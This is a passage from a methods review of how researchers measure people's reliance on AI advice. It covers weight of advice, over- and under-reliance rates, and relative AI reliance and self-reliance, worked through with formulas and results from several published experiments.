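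The model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment was far too high, so people should have deviated from it by a large amount. In both experiments, people with clear models deviated less than people with opaque models (p = .003 and p < .001), so seeing the calculation made them worse at correcting the error. For the two-bathroom apartment, deviation did not differ significantly between clear and opaque models in either experiment, but price errors were larger with clear models in both. People who had no model did better on the two-bathroom apartment than people who had one.

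### What weight of advice added

Like the agreement fraction, deviation mixes the influence of the advice with how close people already were to it. For anyone who moves towards the advice without passing it,

deviation = (1 − weight of advice) × distance between first estimate and advice

To separate the two, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a third experiment with 1,000 new participants. About 200 saw each of the four formats, and another 200 saw the opaque eight-feature model labeled "Human Expert".

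In a pilot, people gave a first estimate for one apartment, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. Those with the clear two-feature model began to give first estimates that were closer to predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned how the model priced bathrooms and square footage. Weight of advice misses this influence because it measures only changes made after the first estimate. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before they mentioned a model.

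Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model (p = .205), and neither did deviation. This planned comparison changed both the number of features and whether people could see the calculation. The appendix reports a separate test for each, and weight of advice did differ between transparent and opaque models (p = .001), which the main text doesn't mention. Judging by the signs of the reported tests, people gave more weight to the transparent models. In the planned comparison, a smaller and uncertain opposite effect of having only two features seems to have hidden this difference.

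The experiment's formula used absolute values, so a person who moved away from the model's prediction would also have raised the average weight. This makes the size of the weights harder to interpret, but it would distort the comparison between formats only if people moved away more often with one format than with another.

| Measure | Experiments | Format it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | 1 and 2 | clear model with two features |
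| Deviation on ordinary apartments, clear two-feature against opaque eight-feature | 1, 2 and 3 | neither |
| Weight of advice, same comparison | 3 | neither |
| Weight of advice, both clear models against both opaque ones | 3 | probably clear models, if more weight is better |
| Correction of the error on the three-bathroom apartment | 1 and 2 | opaque models |
| Correction of the same error | 3 | neither |

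The last two rows differ although the apartment and the models were the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who had already priced each apartment themselves were more likely to have noticed an odd layout. They also saw their own first estimate on the screen when they made their final one. People in the earlier experiments instead saw their guess of the model's prediction, and those with a clear model often guessed accurately a prediction that was too high. In either case, asking for a first estimate, which weight of advice requires, may have removed the harm that the clear models did in the earlier experiments.

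A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, supports the idea that people had overlooked the layout. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and they didn't give a first estimate. They saw two apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued one of them, which was only 350 square feet, at $1.14 million. Half the participants saw a red message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated predictions (p < .001 for both apartments). With the message, the difference between the clear and opaque models was no longer significant, and people corrected both predictions more. A designer could keep the clear model and add a warning for unusual cases.

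### The same number from a person or an algorithm

Logg and colleagues used weight of advice to compare responses to the same advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and estimated again. Some read that the advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged 415 guesses.

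The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label (p = .003). Logg and colleagues call this "algorithm appreciation" and also found it with forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, most expected distrust of algorithms instead.

In the photograph experiment, putting more weight on the advice was almost always better, because the person weighed 164 pounds. Someone who first guessed 150 would have needed a weight of advice of about 1.08 to be exactly right. Both groups therefore moved much too little. The usual target of 0.5 doesn't apply, since it assumes advice from one random person, not an average of hundreds. Because nobody in this experiment received bad advice, the result can't show whether the word "algorithm" would also have led people to accept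 a bad estimate more readily. In a later experiment, professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Himmelstein and Budescu included these data in their reanalysis. The algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice outright, but did not make those who compromised move further. The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 therefore doesn't mean that a typical person moved 15 percentage points further towards the advice.

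The preference for algorithms did not reappear when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared their opaque eight-feature model with the same predictions from a "Human Expert" (p = .704 for weight of advice). They suggest this is because people had more experience with the adviser, over twelve apartments. The human adviser was also an expert, which is a tougher comparison for an algorithm than the ordinary participants in the photograph experiment. The more recent forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, also compared AI with an expert and found no reliable difference, though with far fewer people.

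### Good advice and bad advice

The simplest way to find out whether people give more weight to right advice than to wrong advice is to calculate the weight of advice separately for each. In the worked example, the average weight with format A is 0.40 for right advice and 0.10 for wrong advice. With format B, the averages are 0.80 and 0.50. The difference is 0.30 in both formats.

Numerical advice is harder to sort, because it is rarely exactly right. Researchers could count advice as good when it is closer to the true value than the person's first estimate. But advice that fails this test can still help. If the true value is 60, the first estimate 50 and the advice 80, the advice has twice the person's error, yet moving a third of the way towards it gives exactly 60. It may be better to compare each person's weight with the best weight, or to leave weights aside and measure how much the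 error shrank:

improvement = |first estimate − true value| − |final estimate − true value|

The forecasting experiment also reports this measure. In its first eight rounds, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6. The experiment had no group that revised its forecasts without advice, so some of that improvement may have come from thinking about the forecast a second time. A large improvement may also reflect excellent advice more than participants' skill in judging it, so researchers need both the weights and the errors.

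Recent studies seldom report weight of advice separately for good and bad advice. The 2026 forecasting experiment reports it only by source. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) comes closer by reporting separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect AI recommendations. When the data include people's initial decisions, these rates cover only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. When they don't, the researchers take the difference between the average decisions of people with and without AI advice, and divide it by the share of people without advice who disagreed with the AI. Like weight of advice, this is a ratio of actual to possible movement, but for groups instead of individuals. The researchers set it to 0 when it is negative or above 1, or when everyone without advice already agreed with the AI. Other researchers would exclude these unanimous cases, and counting them as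 0 makes people look less willing to accept advice than they are.

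## Over-reliance and under-reliance: explanations, forced reflection and a devil's advocate

Researchers can sort people's mistakes by whether the AI was right. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, calculate them as two rates:

over-reliance = wrong final answers after wrong advice / all wrong advice

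under-reliance = wrong final answers after right advice / all right advice

With format A in the worked example, people give 12 wrong answers in the 30 cases where the AI is wrong and 12 in the 70 where it is right, so over-reliance is 40% and under-reliance is 17%. With format B, the counts are 20 and 4, so over-reliance is 67% and under-reliance is 6%. People make 24 mistakes with either format, but a researcher who measured only over-reliance would recommend format A, and one who measured only under-reliance would recommend format B.

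Without using any judgement, a person can get an over-reliance rate of zero by rejecting every recommendation, or an under-reliance rate of zero by accepting every one. In the worked example, someone who rejected everything would finish with only 30 right answers. Even so, researchers often report only one of the two rates, usually over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, still has over-reliance but not under-reliance in its full title.

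Together, the two rates determine how many final answers are wrong:

share of wrong final answers = share of wrong advice × over-reliance + share of right advice × under-reliance

For format A this is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.17 = 0.24, and for format B it is 0.30 × 0.67 + 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.24. Because the AI is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30, a rise of one percentage point in under-reliance lowers accuracy more than twice as much as the same rise in over-reliance.

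### One name, several totals

Researchers don't all divide by the same total. The table applies three common choices to the worked example.

| Worked example | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, share of all wrong advice | 12/30 = 40% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Over-reliance, share of all initial disagreements | 2/40 = 5% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Over-reliance, share of cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 2/20 = 10% | 10/20 = 50% |
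| Under-reliance, share of all right advice | 12/70 = 17% | 4/70 = 6% |
| Under-reliance, share of all initial disagreements | 12/40 = 30% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Under-reliance, share of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 12/20 = 60% | 4/20 = 20% |

In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide both kinds of mistake by all initial disagreements. They count over-reliance only when people changed a right first answer to a wrong one. This excludes the ten cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, so format A's over-reliance falls from 40% to 5% even though people behaved the same way.

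Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, count only initial disagreements too, but they separate those in which the AI was wrong from those in which it was right. On the worked example, their formulas give over-reliance of 10% and 50% and under-reliance of 60% and 20%. (Subtracting these figures from 100% gives relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, the subject of the next section.)

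Format A has the lower over-reliance in every row, but only because both groups gave the same first answers. If one group had made more of the AI's mistakes in its first answers, its over-reliance would have been higher as a share of all wrong advice, even if the advice had changed nobody's mind. A reader who sees over-reliance of 10% in one paper and 40% in another can't tell which format is worse without checking the formulas.

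### Making people think about the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce over-reliance by changing when people see advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. In medicine, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors' quick judgements at the moment of decision. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca and colleagues designed three for AI advice.

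Their 199 participants, all online workers, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Both choices came from lists of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates.

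The researchers compared six presentation formats:

- no AI
- explanation: the AI's suggestions appeared immediately, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour
- uncertainty: the same, plus a confidence figure when the AI was unsure
- on demand: people saw the suggestions and explanation only if they clicked a button
- update: people answered first, then saw the suggestions and explanation and could change their answer
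- wait: people saw the suggestions and explanation after 30 seconds

The last three are the cognitive forcing formats. "Update" is a sequential design, so the first answer is part of the treatment, whereas most researchers collect it only to measure reliance.

Each participant judged 12 meals in each of two formats, not counting practice. The table shows the results for the ingredient participants chose to remove, with the two ordinary explanation formats combined into one group and the three forcing formats into another.

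| Ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: person was right | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: person was right | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% (p = .003), and the three forcing formats did not differ significantly from each other. When the researchers also counted the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. When the AI was wrong, people did much better with forcing than with ordinary explanations, but still much worse than people who had no AI.

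Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would make people more accurate overall, but it didn't. They don't report under-reliance, but we can estimate it because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. People with ordinary explanations were correct on 8% of those meals and 56% of all meals, which implies that they were correct on about 72% of the meals the AI got right. With forcing, the same calculation gives 67%, so under-reliance rose from about 28% to 33%. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and the increase may be due to chance. But they show how a 5-point loss on three quarters of the meals can nearly cancel a 19-point gain on the other quarter.

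Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, citing this experiment. The over-reliance figures support their claim, but the unchanged overall accuracy makes it less convincing.

The results also depend on which mistakes count as over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues count only those in which the person chose the AI's wrong ingredient. Ma and colleagues' formula counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice, which would give 92% for ordinary explanations and 73% for forcing. The same formula would give 51% for people who never saw the AI and so couldn't have relied on it. The no-AI group is a better baseline. Compared with that group, ordinary explanations raised the share of mistakes on these meals from 51% to 92%.

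Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who enjoy it less, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. With ordinary explanations, people low in this trait followed wrong advice 50% of the time, against 77% for people high in it. But both groups rarely chose the right ingredient (9% and 8%), because people low in the trait more often made a different mistake. Measuring only over-reliance would therefore make them look much better at handling bad advice than people high in the trait. Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance only among people high in the trait, from 77% to 57%.

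Participants found the forcing formats more complex than ordinary explanations. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, they rated forcing 3.6, ordinary explanations 3.8 and no AI 3.1. The difference between forcing and ordinary explanations was significant only among people high in need for cognition. But the more people liked or trusted a format, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. This is the main evidence for the researchers' conclusion that effective formats are less popular.

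Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The paper also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This might help explain why ordinary explanations did so badly in the meal task. To catch the AI's mistake, people had to compare its list of ingredients with the picture, which was probably about as much work as finding the right ingredient themselves.

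### A recommender, an analyser and a devil's advocate

Ma and colleagues asked whether the AI should give a recommendation at all. Their 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with the AI's help. In pilot tests, people working alone got about 80% right. Some participants worked with a model that was right on 90% of the items and others with one that was right on 65%, and the researchers told each participant their model's accuracy.

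The AI had one of three roles:

- recommender: it named the most likely category and highlighted words for and against it
- analyser: it highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as likely, but recommended neither
- devil's advocate: it highlighted only words that counted against the person's first answer and suggested an alternative, even when the model's own prediction matched that answer

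| Measure | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser (p < .01) | lower with the analyser (p < .001) and the devil's advocate (p < .05) than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | lower with the recommender than with the analyser (p < .01) or the devil's advocate (p < .001) | highest with the devil's advocate |
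| Final accuracy | higher with the recommender than with the analyser (p < .001) or the devil's advocate (p < .05) | highest with the analyser, but significantly so only against the devil's advocate (p < .001) |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate lowers over-reliance and raises under-reliance, while the recommender does the reverse. This fits the general pattern, but with the more accurate AI they report no significant difference in over-reliance between the two. They had little data to detect one, because that AI was wrong on only 2 of the 20 items, so each person's over-reliance could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

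The best role changed with the AI's accuracy, and the equation at the start of this section suggests one reason. With the 90% model, one percentage point of under-reliance lowers accuracy nine times as much as one point of over-reliance, because the advice is right on 18 items and wrong on 2. With the 65% model, the ratio is less than two. When the AI is very accurate, a role that encourages doubt can therefore prevent few mistakes but cause many. Someone who looked only at over-reliance with the 90% model would prefer the devil's advocate to the analyser and might miss that the recommender led to the most accurate decisions.

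The devil's advocate can also change a person's answer when the person and the model initially agree. Its objections may lead the person from a shared wrong answer to the right one (pattern 001), or from a shared right answer to a wrong one (110). Many measures, including rates based on initial disagreements, leave out both kinds of change, which may have mattered in this experiment. With the less accurate AI, people did better with the analyser or the devil's advocate than with the recommender when they and the model had both been wrong, though the researchers didn't test this difference for significance.

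"Reliance" is also a slightly odd word for two of the three roles. People in the analyser and devil's advocate groups never saw the model's prediction, so "wrong advice" there means only that the unseen prediction was wrong. In those groups, the rates measure how often people made mistakes on items the model got wrong and on items it got right.

Participants were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that a system could switch roles from case to case, recommending an answer when its confidence is high and only analysing the options when its confidence is low.

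### Explanations that depend on the person's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to reduce over-reliance and under-reliance when each was most likely. In their experiments, laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. In each of 30 cases, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

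Trust predicted both mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. If the two mistakes mostly happen at different times, a designer may be able to reduce one without increasing the other.

The researchers therefore gave people a supporting explanation when their trust was below 5, and a counter-explanation, with reasons why the AI might be wrong, when trust was above 8. They tested whether one error fell "without an equal increase" in the other by adding the two rates, and called the sum "total inappropriate reliance".

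When users' trust was low, showing them supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the task and the AI, and total inappropriate reliance by 9–38%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and total inappropriate reliance by 19–36%. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and the doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations.

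The explanations may not be the only cause of the improvement. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause after the advice, without any explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for 10 seconds before the advice when trust was low, did not reduce inappropriate reliance.

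The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with a language model, LLaMA 3.1, and had 30 people in each group.

| Initial disagreements on science questions | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Right final answers at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

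The total depends on what the researchers divide by. In the worked example, changing from format A to format B removes 8 mistakes of under-reliance and adds 8 of over-reliance. With Srinivasan and Thomason's formulas, under-reliance falls by 40 points and over-reliance rises by 40, so the total stays at 70%. With Ma and colleagues' formulas, under-reliance falls by 11 points and over-reliance rises by 27, so the total rises from 57% to 72%. It rises because eight answers are a larger share of the 30 cases with wrong advice than of the 70 with right advice. Someone looking for an "equal increase" would therefore call the change neutral with the first set of formulas and harmful with the second, although people give 76 right answers with either format. Srinivasan and Thomason also found that right answers became more common, so their own conclusion doesn't rest on the total alone.

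The evidence is still fairly thin. Each group had 20 or 30 people, and the researchers pooled all cases, so people who often reported low trust counted for more in the low-trust results. When the researchers calculated rates for each person instead, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust cases. A real system would also need to estimate its user's trust. The researchers tried to predict trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI, but their methods were poor at detecting when it was low or high.

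### When one mistake costs more

Adding the two rates treats both mistakes as equally bad. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company building an AI for clinicians may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable when a clinician accepts wrong advice. Ma and colleagues suggest a devil's advocate for high-risk decisions in which over-reliance is the main danger. If accepting wrong advice can kill a patient and rejecting right advice only means another blood test, a researcher may reasonably concentrate on over-reliance, and might even make most of the advice in the experiment wrong to measure over-reliance precisely.

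But over-reliance alone sets no limit on how much good advice people may reject. Srinivasan and Thomason propose a utility function to balance the two errors, without specifying one. A simple version needs only a cost ratio k, which says how many times worse a mistake after wrong advice is than a mistake after right advice:

cost per case = k × share of wrong advice × over-reliance + share of right advice × under-reliance

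Here over-reliance must be a share of all wrong advice, and under-reliance a share of all right advice. The table shows the number of mistakes per 100 cases, and includes a person who ignores the AI and keeps every first answer. That person makes 10 mistakes when the AI is wrong and 20 when it is right.

| Worked example: cost ratio k | Format A | Format B | AI ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 14 | 25 |
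| 1 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 48 | 64 | 50 |
| 5 | 72 | 104 | 70 |

Format B is better when k is below 1, and format A is better when k is above 1. But if k is above 4, people would do better to ignore the AI than to use either format. A researcher who compared only the two formats would miss this, so the comparison should include people's unaided answers.

The same method can be used to evaluate cognitive forcing. In every 100 meals, people with ordinary explanations made about 23 mistakes after wrong advice and 21 after right advice. With forcing, they made about 18 and 25. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the formats are almost equal. If mistakes after wrong advice count five times as much, forcing reduces the weighted total by about 15%. The estimates are rough, but a designer can see that the recommendation depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted.

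The cost ratio needs a justification. In the worked example, if k is above 5, the best strategy under the formula is to do the opposite of what the AI recommends, even though this produces 70 wrong answers. This happens because the formula weights mistakes by whether the AI was wrong, not by the harm they do. A doctor who over-relies by accepting a wrong all-clear and a doctor who under-relies by dismissing a correct warning both miss a tumour, and their patients are equally badly off.

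A high ratio makes more sense when the AI always recommends the same action. For example, if an AI issues alerts only to recommend an irreversible operation, accepting a wrong alert leads to needless surgery, while rejecting a right one may only cause a delay. When the AI can recommend either acting or not acting, researchers would do better to weight missed tumours and false alarms separately and count how many of each a format produces.

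## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance: explanations in detecting fake hotel reviews

Over-reliance and under-reliance count failures. Schemmer and colleagues count successes instead, and only in cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. Of the eight patterns, 011 and 010 cover the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and 101 and 100 those where the person was first right and the AI wrong. Each pair gives one rate:

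relative AI reliance (RAIR) = 011 / (011 + 010)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = 101 / (101 + 100)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of mistakes that people correct when the AI gives them the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers that people keep when the AI contradicts them.

| Worked example | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |
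| RSR | 18/20 = 90% | 10/20 = 50% |

Format B is 40 points better on RAIR and format A is 40 points better on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues call this pair of rates the appropriateness of reliance. It shows a trade-off that can't be seen from the totals, since both formats led to 76 right answers, but it doesn't determine which format to choose. Someone who scored 100% on both rates would take every useful correction and resist every harmful one. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, because some of an AI's errors are random and leave nothing for a person to detect.

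Raees and Papangelis list relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance among the common measures of appropriate reliance, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both in a study of laypeople who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart.

### Why the confirmed cases drop out

Earlier researchers often reported how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. In the worked example, people follow correct advice in 83% of cases with format A and 94% with format B. Both figures are high mainly because they include the 50 answers that were right from the start. RAIR excludes those answers, which widens the gap between the formats from 11 percentage points to 40.

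Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the AI's advice confirms the person's initial answer, because keeping that answer doesn't show whom the person relied on, and they regard abandoning it as collaboration rather than reliance. When there are more than two options, their measures also leave out cases in which the person and the AI give different wrong answers.

A drawback of RAIR and RSR is that they use fewer cases, only 40 of the 100 in the worked example. In the hotel-review experiment, where each person judged 16 reviews and the AI was wrong on 8, a typical participant's RAIR and RSR would each be based on about four reviews.

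### A pair of rates and a yes-or-no definition

Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriateness of reliance" for the two rates, which are a matter of degree, and "appropriate reliance" for complementary performance, which people either achieve or don't. Many different pairs of rates can qualify. If people keep every answer that the AI confirms, they do better than the AI alone when

RSR × disagreements where the person was right > (1 − RAIR) × disagreements where the AI was right

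and better than they would have done alone when

RAIR × disagreements where the AI was right > (1 − RSR) × disagreements where the person was right

In the worked example, both formats meet both conditions (18 > 12 and 8 > 2 with format A, 10 > 4 and 16 > 10 with format B), so the yes-or-no definition can't distinguish between them.

The formula in the 2023 paper includes only the first condition. That is enough when the AI is at least as accurate as the person, but in the hotel-review experiment people were more accurate than the AI on the selected reviews. Participants who saw advice without explanations were right in 55.5% of cases before the advice and 53.9% after it. Because their final accuracy was above the AI's 50%, they achieved complementary performance according to the formula, even though the advice had, if anything, made them slightly less accurate. Schemmer and colleagues report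 their results using their definition, not the formula, and correctly conclude that neither group achieved complementary performance.

### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

The researchers recruited 200 people and excluded one who failed a check. Of the remaining 199, 100 saw only the AI's verdict that a review was genuine or fake. The other 99 also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict, which showed the direction of each word's influence and its strength on a three-level scale. The researchers produced the highlighting with LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each feature of a case contributed to a model's prediction.

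The design was sequential, and participants rated their confidence in each answer. They received feedback on two practice reviews but none after that, and they were not told how accurate the AI was. Schemmer and colleagues expected the highlighting to raise RAIR. They did not predict a direction for RSR, because an explanation that makes no sense might reveal that the advice is wrong, while the mere presence of an explanation might make the AI look competent.

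| Measure | Bare advice | Highlighted words | p | Verdict on the highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% | .05 | helps |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% | .54 | no clear effect |
| Final answers right | 53.9% | 56.3% | not significant | no clear effect |
| Change from first to final accuracy | −1.6 points | +2.5 points | .02 | helps |
| Complementary performance | no | no | – | neither format works |
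| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 | not significant | no clear effect |

A designer could use this table to argue for adopting the highlighting, leaving it out, or withdrawing the AI altogether. Schemmer and colleagues favor adopting it, concluding that explanations can reduce under-reliance and thereby improve performance.

Both favourable results are weaker than they look. The test statistic for RAIR (t = 1.95) gives a p of about .053, just above the usual .05 threshold. The change in accuracy differed by 4.0 points between the groups, but 1.7 of those points were there before anyone saw advice, because the group later shown highlighting started with fewer right answers. Measuring the change is reasonable because it removes differences in ability between the groups, but a group that starts with more mistakes also has more to correct.

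### Rare switching can look like good judgement

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR of 71.9% with bare advice as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. An RSR of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of the cases where they had been right. They switched to right advice in 29.6% of the cases where they had been wrong, and the similarity of the two rates is evidence against that interpretation. Someone who never looked at the reviews and switched at random in 29% of disagreements would get a RAIR of 29% and an RSR of 71%.

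The participants kept most of their correct answers because they kept most of their answers, right or wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes the general problem that a user who strongly resists AI avoids misleading advice but also misses useful corrections. Such resistance is not surprising here, because people do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews and the participants had little to judge the advice with. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the sequential design could also explain the low RAIR, since people who have committed to an answer may take less notice of what follows.

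Their second claim is that RAIR didn't rise simply because people followed the AI more often, as this would also have lowered RSR significantly. But a fall that isn't significant may still be real. The 95% interval for the change in RSR, calculated from the reported test, runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. The interval for the change in RAIR runs from roughly zero to a rise of 19. The results are therefore consistent with RSR falling by as much as RAIR appeared to rise. A smaller pretest by the same team had shown signs of a fall in RSR, which the larger experiment neither confirmed nor ruled out.

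Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, by similar amounts. They seem to have followed more of its advice, both correct and incorrect, which is a further hint that the two rates partly reflect a general willingness to switch.

### Combining the two rates

To find out whether people judge advice better, and don't just follow more or less of it, a researcher has to compare how often they adopt right advice with how often they adopt wrong advice. The simplest way is to subtract:

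discernment = RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

People who switch equally often in both situations score 0, whether they always switch, never switch or switch at random. Perfect judgement scores 1. In the hotel-review experiment, the score was 0.01 with bare advice and 0.08 with highlighting, so the highlighting may have taken people from no discernment to a little. If the two rates varied independently, the 95% interval for this 0.07 improvement would run from about −0.05 to 0.19. But people who switch readily tend to have one high rate and one low rate, which would narrow the interval. A proper test therefore needs each participant's data.

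Formats A and B both score 0.30. This equality reflects a particular model of how people decide. Suppose that in 30% of disagreements people know whether the advice is right and act on it, and in the other 70% they guess. With format A, they guess in the AI's favour 14% of the time, which produces the observed 40% relative AI reliance and 90% relative self-reliance. With format B, they do so 71% of the time, which produces 80% and 50%. Under this model, the formats differ only in how people guess.

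Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise, starts from a different picture. Each piece of advice leaves an impression of how credible it is. Right advice seems more credible on average, but the impressions overlap, and the person switches whenever the impression passes some threshold. Researchers usually assume that both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for people who work with decision aids:

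d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

Here z converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. Format A scores −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 and format B scores 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, so under these assumptions people judge advice slightly better with format A. If they kept the same sensitivity but became as willing to switch as people are with format B, accepting half of the wrong advice, they would accept 85% of the right advice, compared with 80% for format B.

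The two combined measures disagree about whether A and B differ, and researchers can't tell from a single pair of rates which is correct. They would need to see how RAIR and RSR change together as people become more or less willing to switch with the same format. One way to trace this is with confidence ratings, which many experiments already collect. For the hotel reviews, the choice of measure hardly matters because d′ is close to zero in both conditions, at 0.04 with bare advice and 0.23 with highlighting.

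The formula for d′ also gives an infinite value if a participant adopts all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, which will happen often with only four reviews behind each rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were human, uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one case to the total. With so few cases, the correction itself affects the result, as a participant who adopts right advice in four cases out of four scores 4.5/5, or 90%, instead of 100%.

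Neither measure distinguishes participants who assess the AI's advice from those who assess only their own first answer. When there are two options and the AI disagrees with a participant, the AI is right exactly when the participant's first answer is wrong. A participant could therefore score well by ignoring the explanation and switching only when unsure of that answer.

### Willingness to switch as a separate quantity

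Signal detection theory also yields a measure of the threshold, the response bias:

bias = −½ × [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

A positive value means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative value means a tendency to accept it. This tendency is the clearest difference between the two formats, with a value of 0.77 for format A and −0.42 for format B.

*Beyond AI advice* shows why it is useful to measure the two quantities separately. It analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. The paper compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. This procedure produced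 more accurate decisions in every data set, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

Judged by RSR alone, the second people did badly, because they rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who received advice. But discernment, calculated from these averages, was about the same, at 0.18 for the second people and 0.14 for those who received advice, with d′ at 0.48 and 0.43. The bias differed far more, at −0.31 and 0.63. Since the AI was right in most of the disagreements, siding with it more often led to more correct decisions. The researchers attribute the weakness of AI advice to both poor discrimination and too little reliance. These averages, which combine very different tasks, suggest that too little reliance accounts for most of the gap between the two procedures.

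Four of the data sets included explanations, in 16 conditions. The researchers thought explanations might raise sensitivity and make people more willing to accept advice, but found no clear pattern in either.

### The same reviews with other people

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, nearly repeated the hotel-review experiment. They used the same collection of reviews, a similar classifier with the same 86% accuracy, and an interface modelled on the earlier one. Their 302 participants each judged 24 reviews, and the advice was again right on half of them. One group saw only the advice, one also saw words highlighted by LIME, and one also read a short explanation written by ChatGPT. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes: a 50-cent bonus for every right answer, the same bonus with an 80-cent penalty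 for every wrong one, and a bonus only for right answers within 30 seconds.

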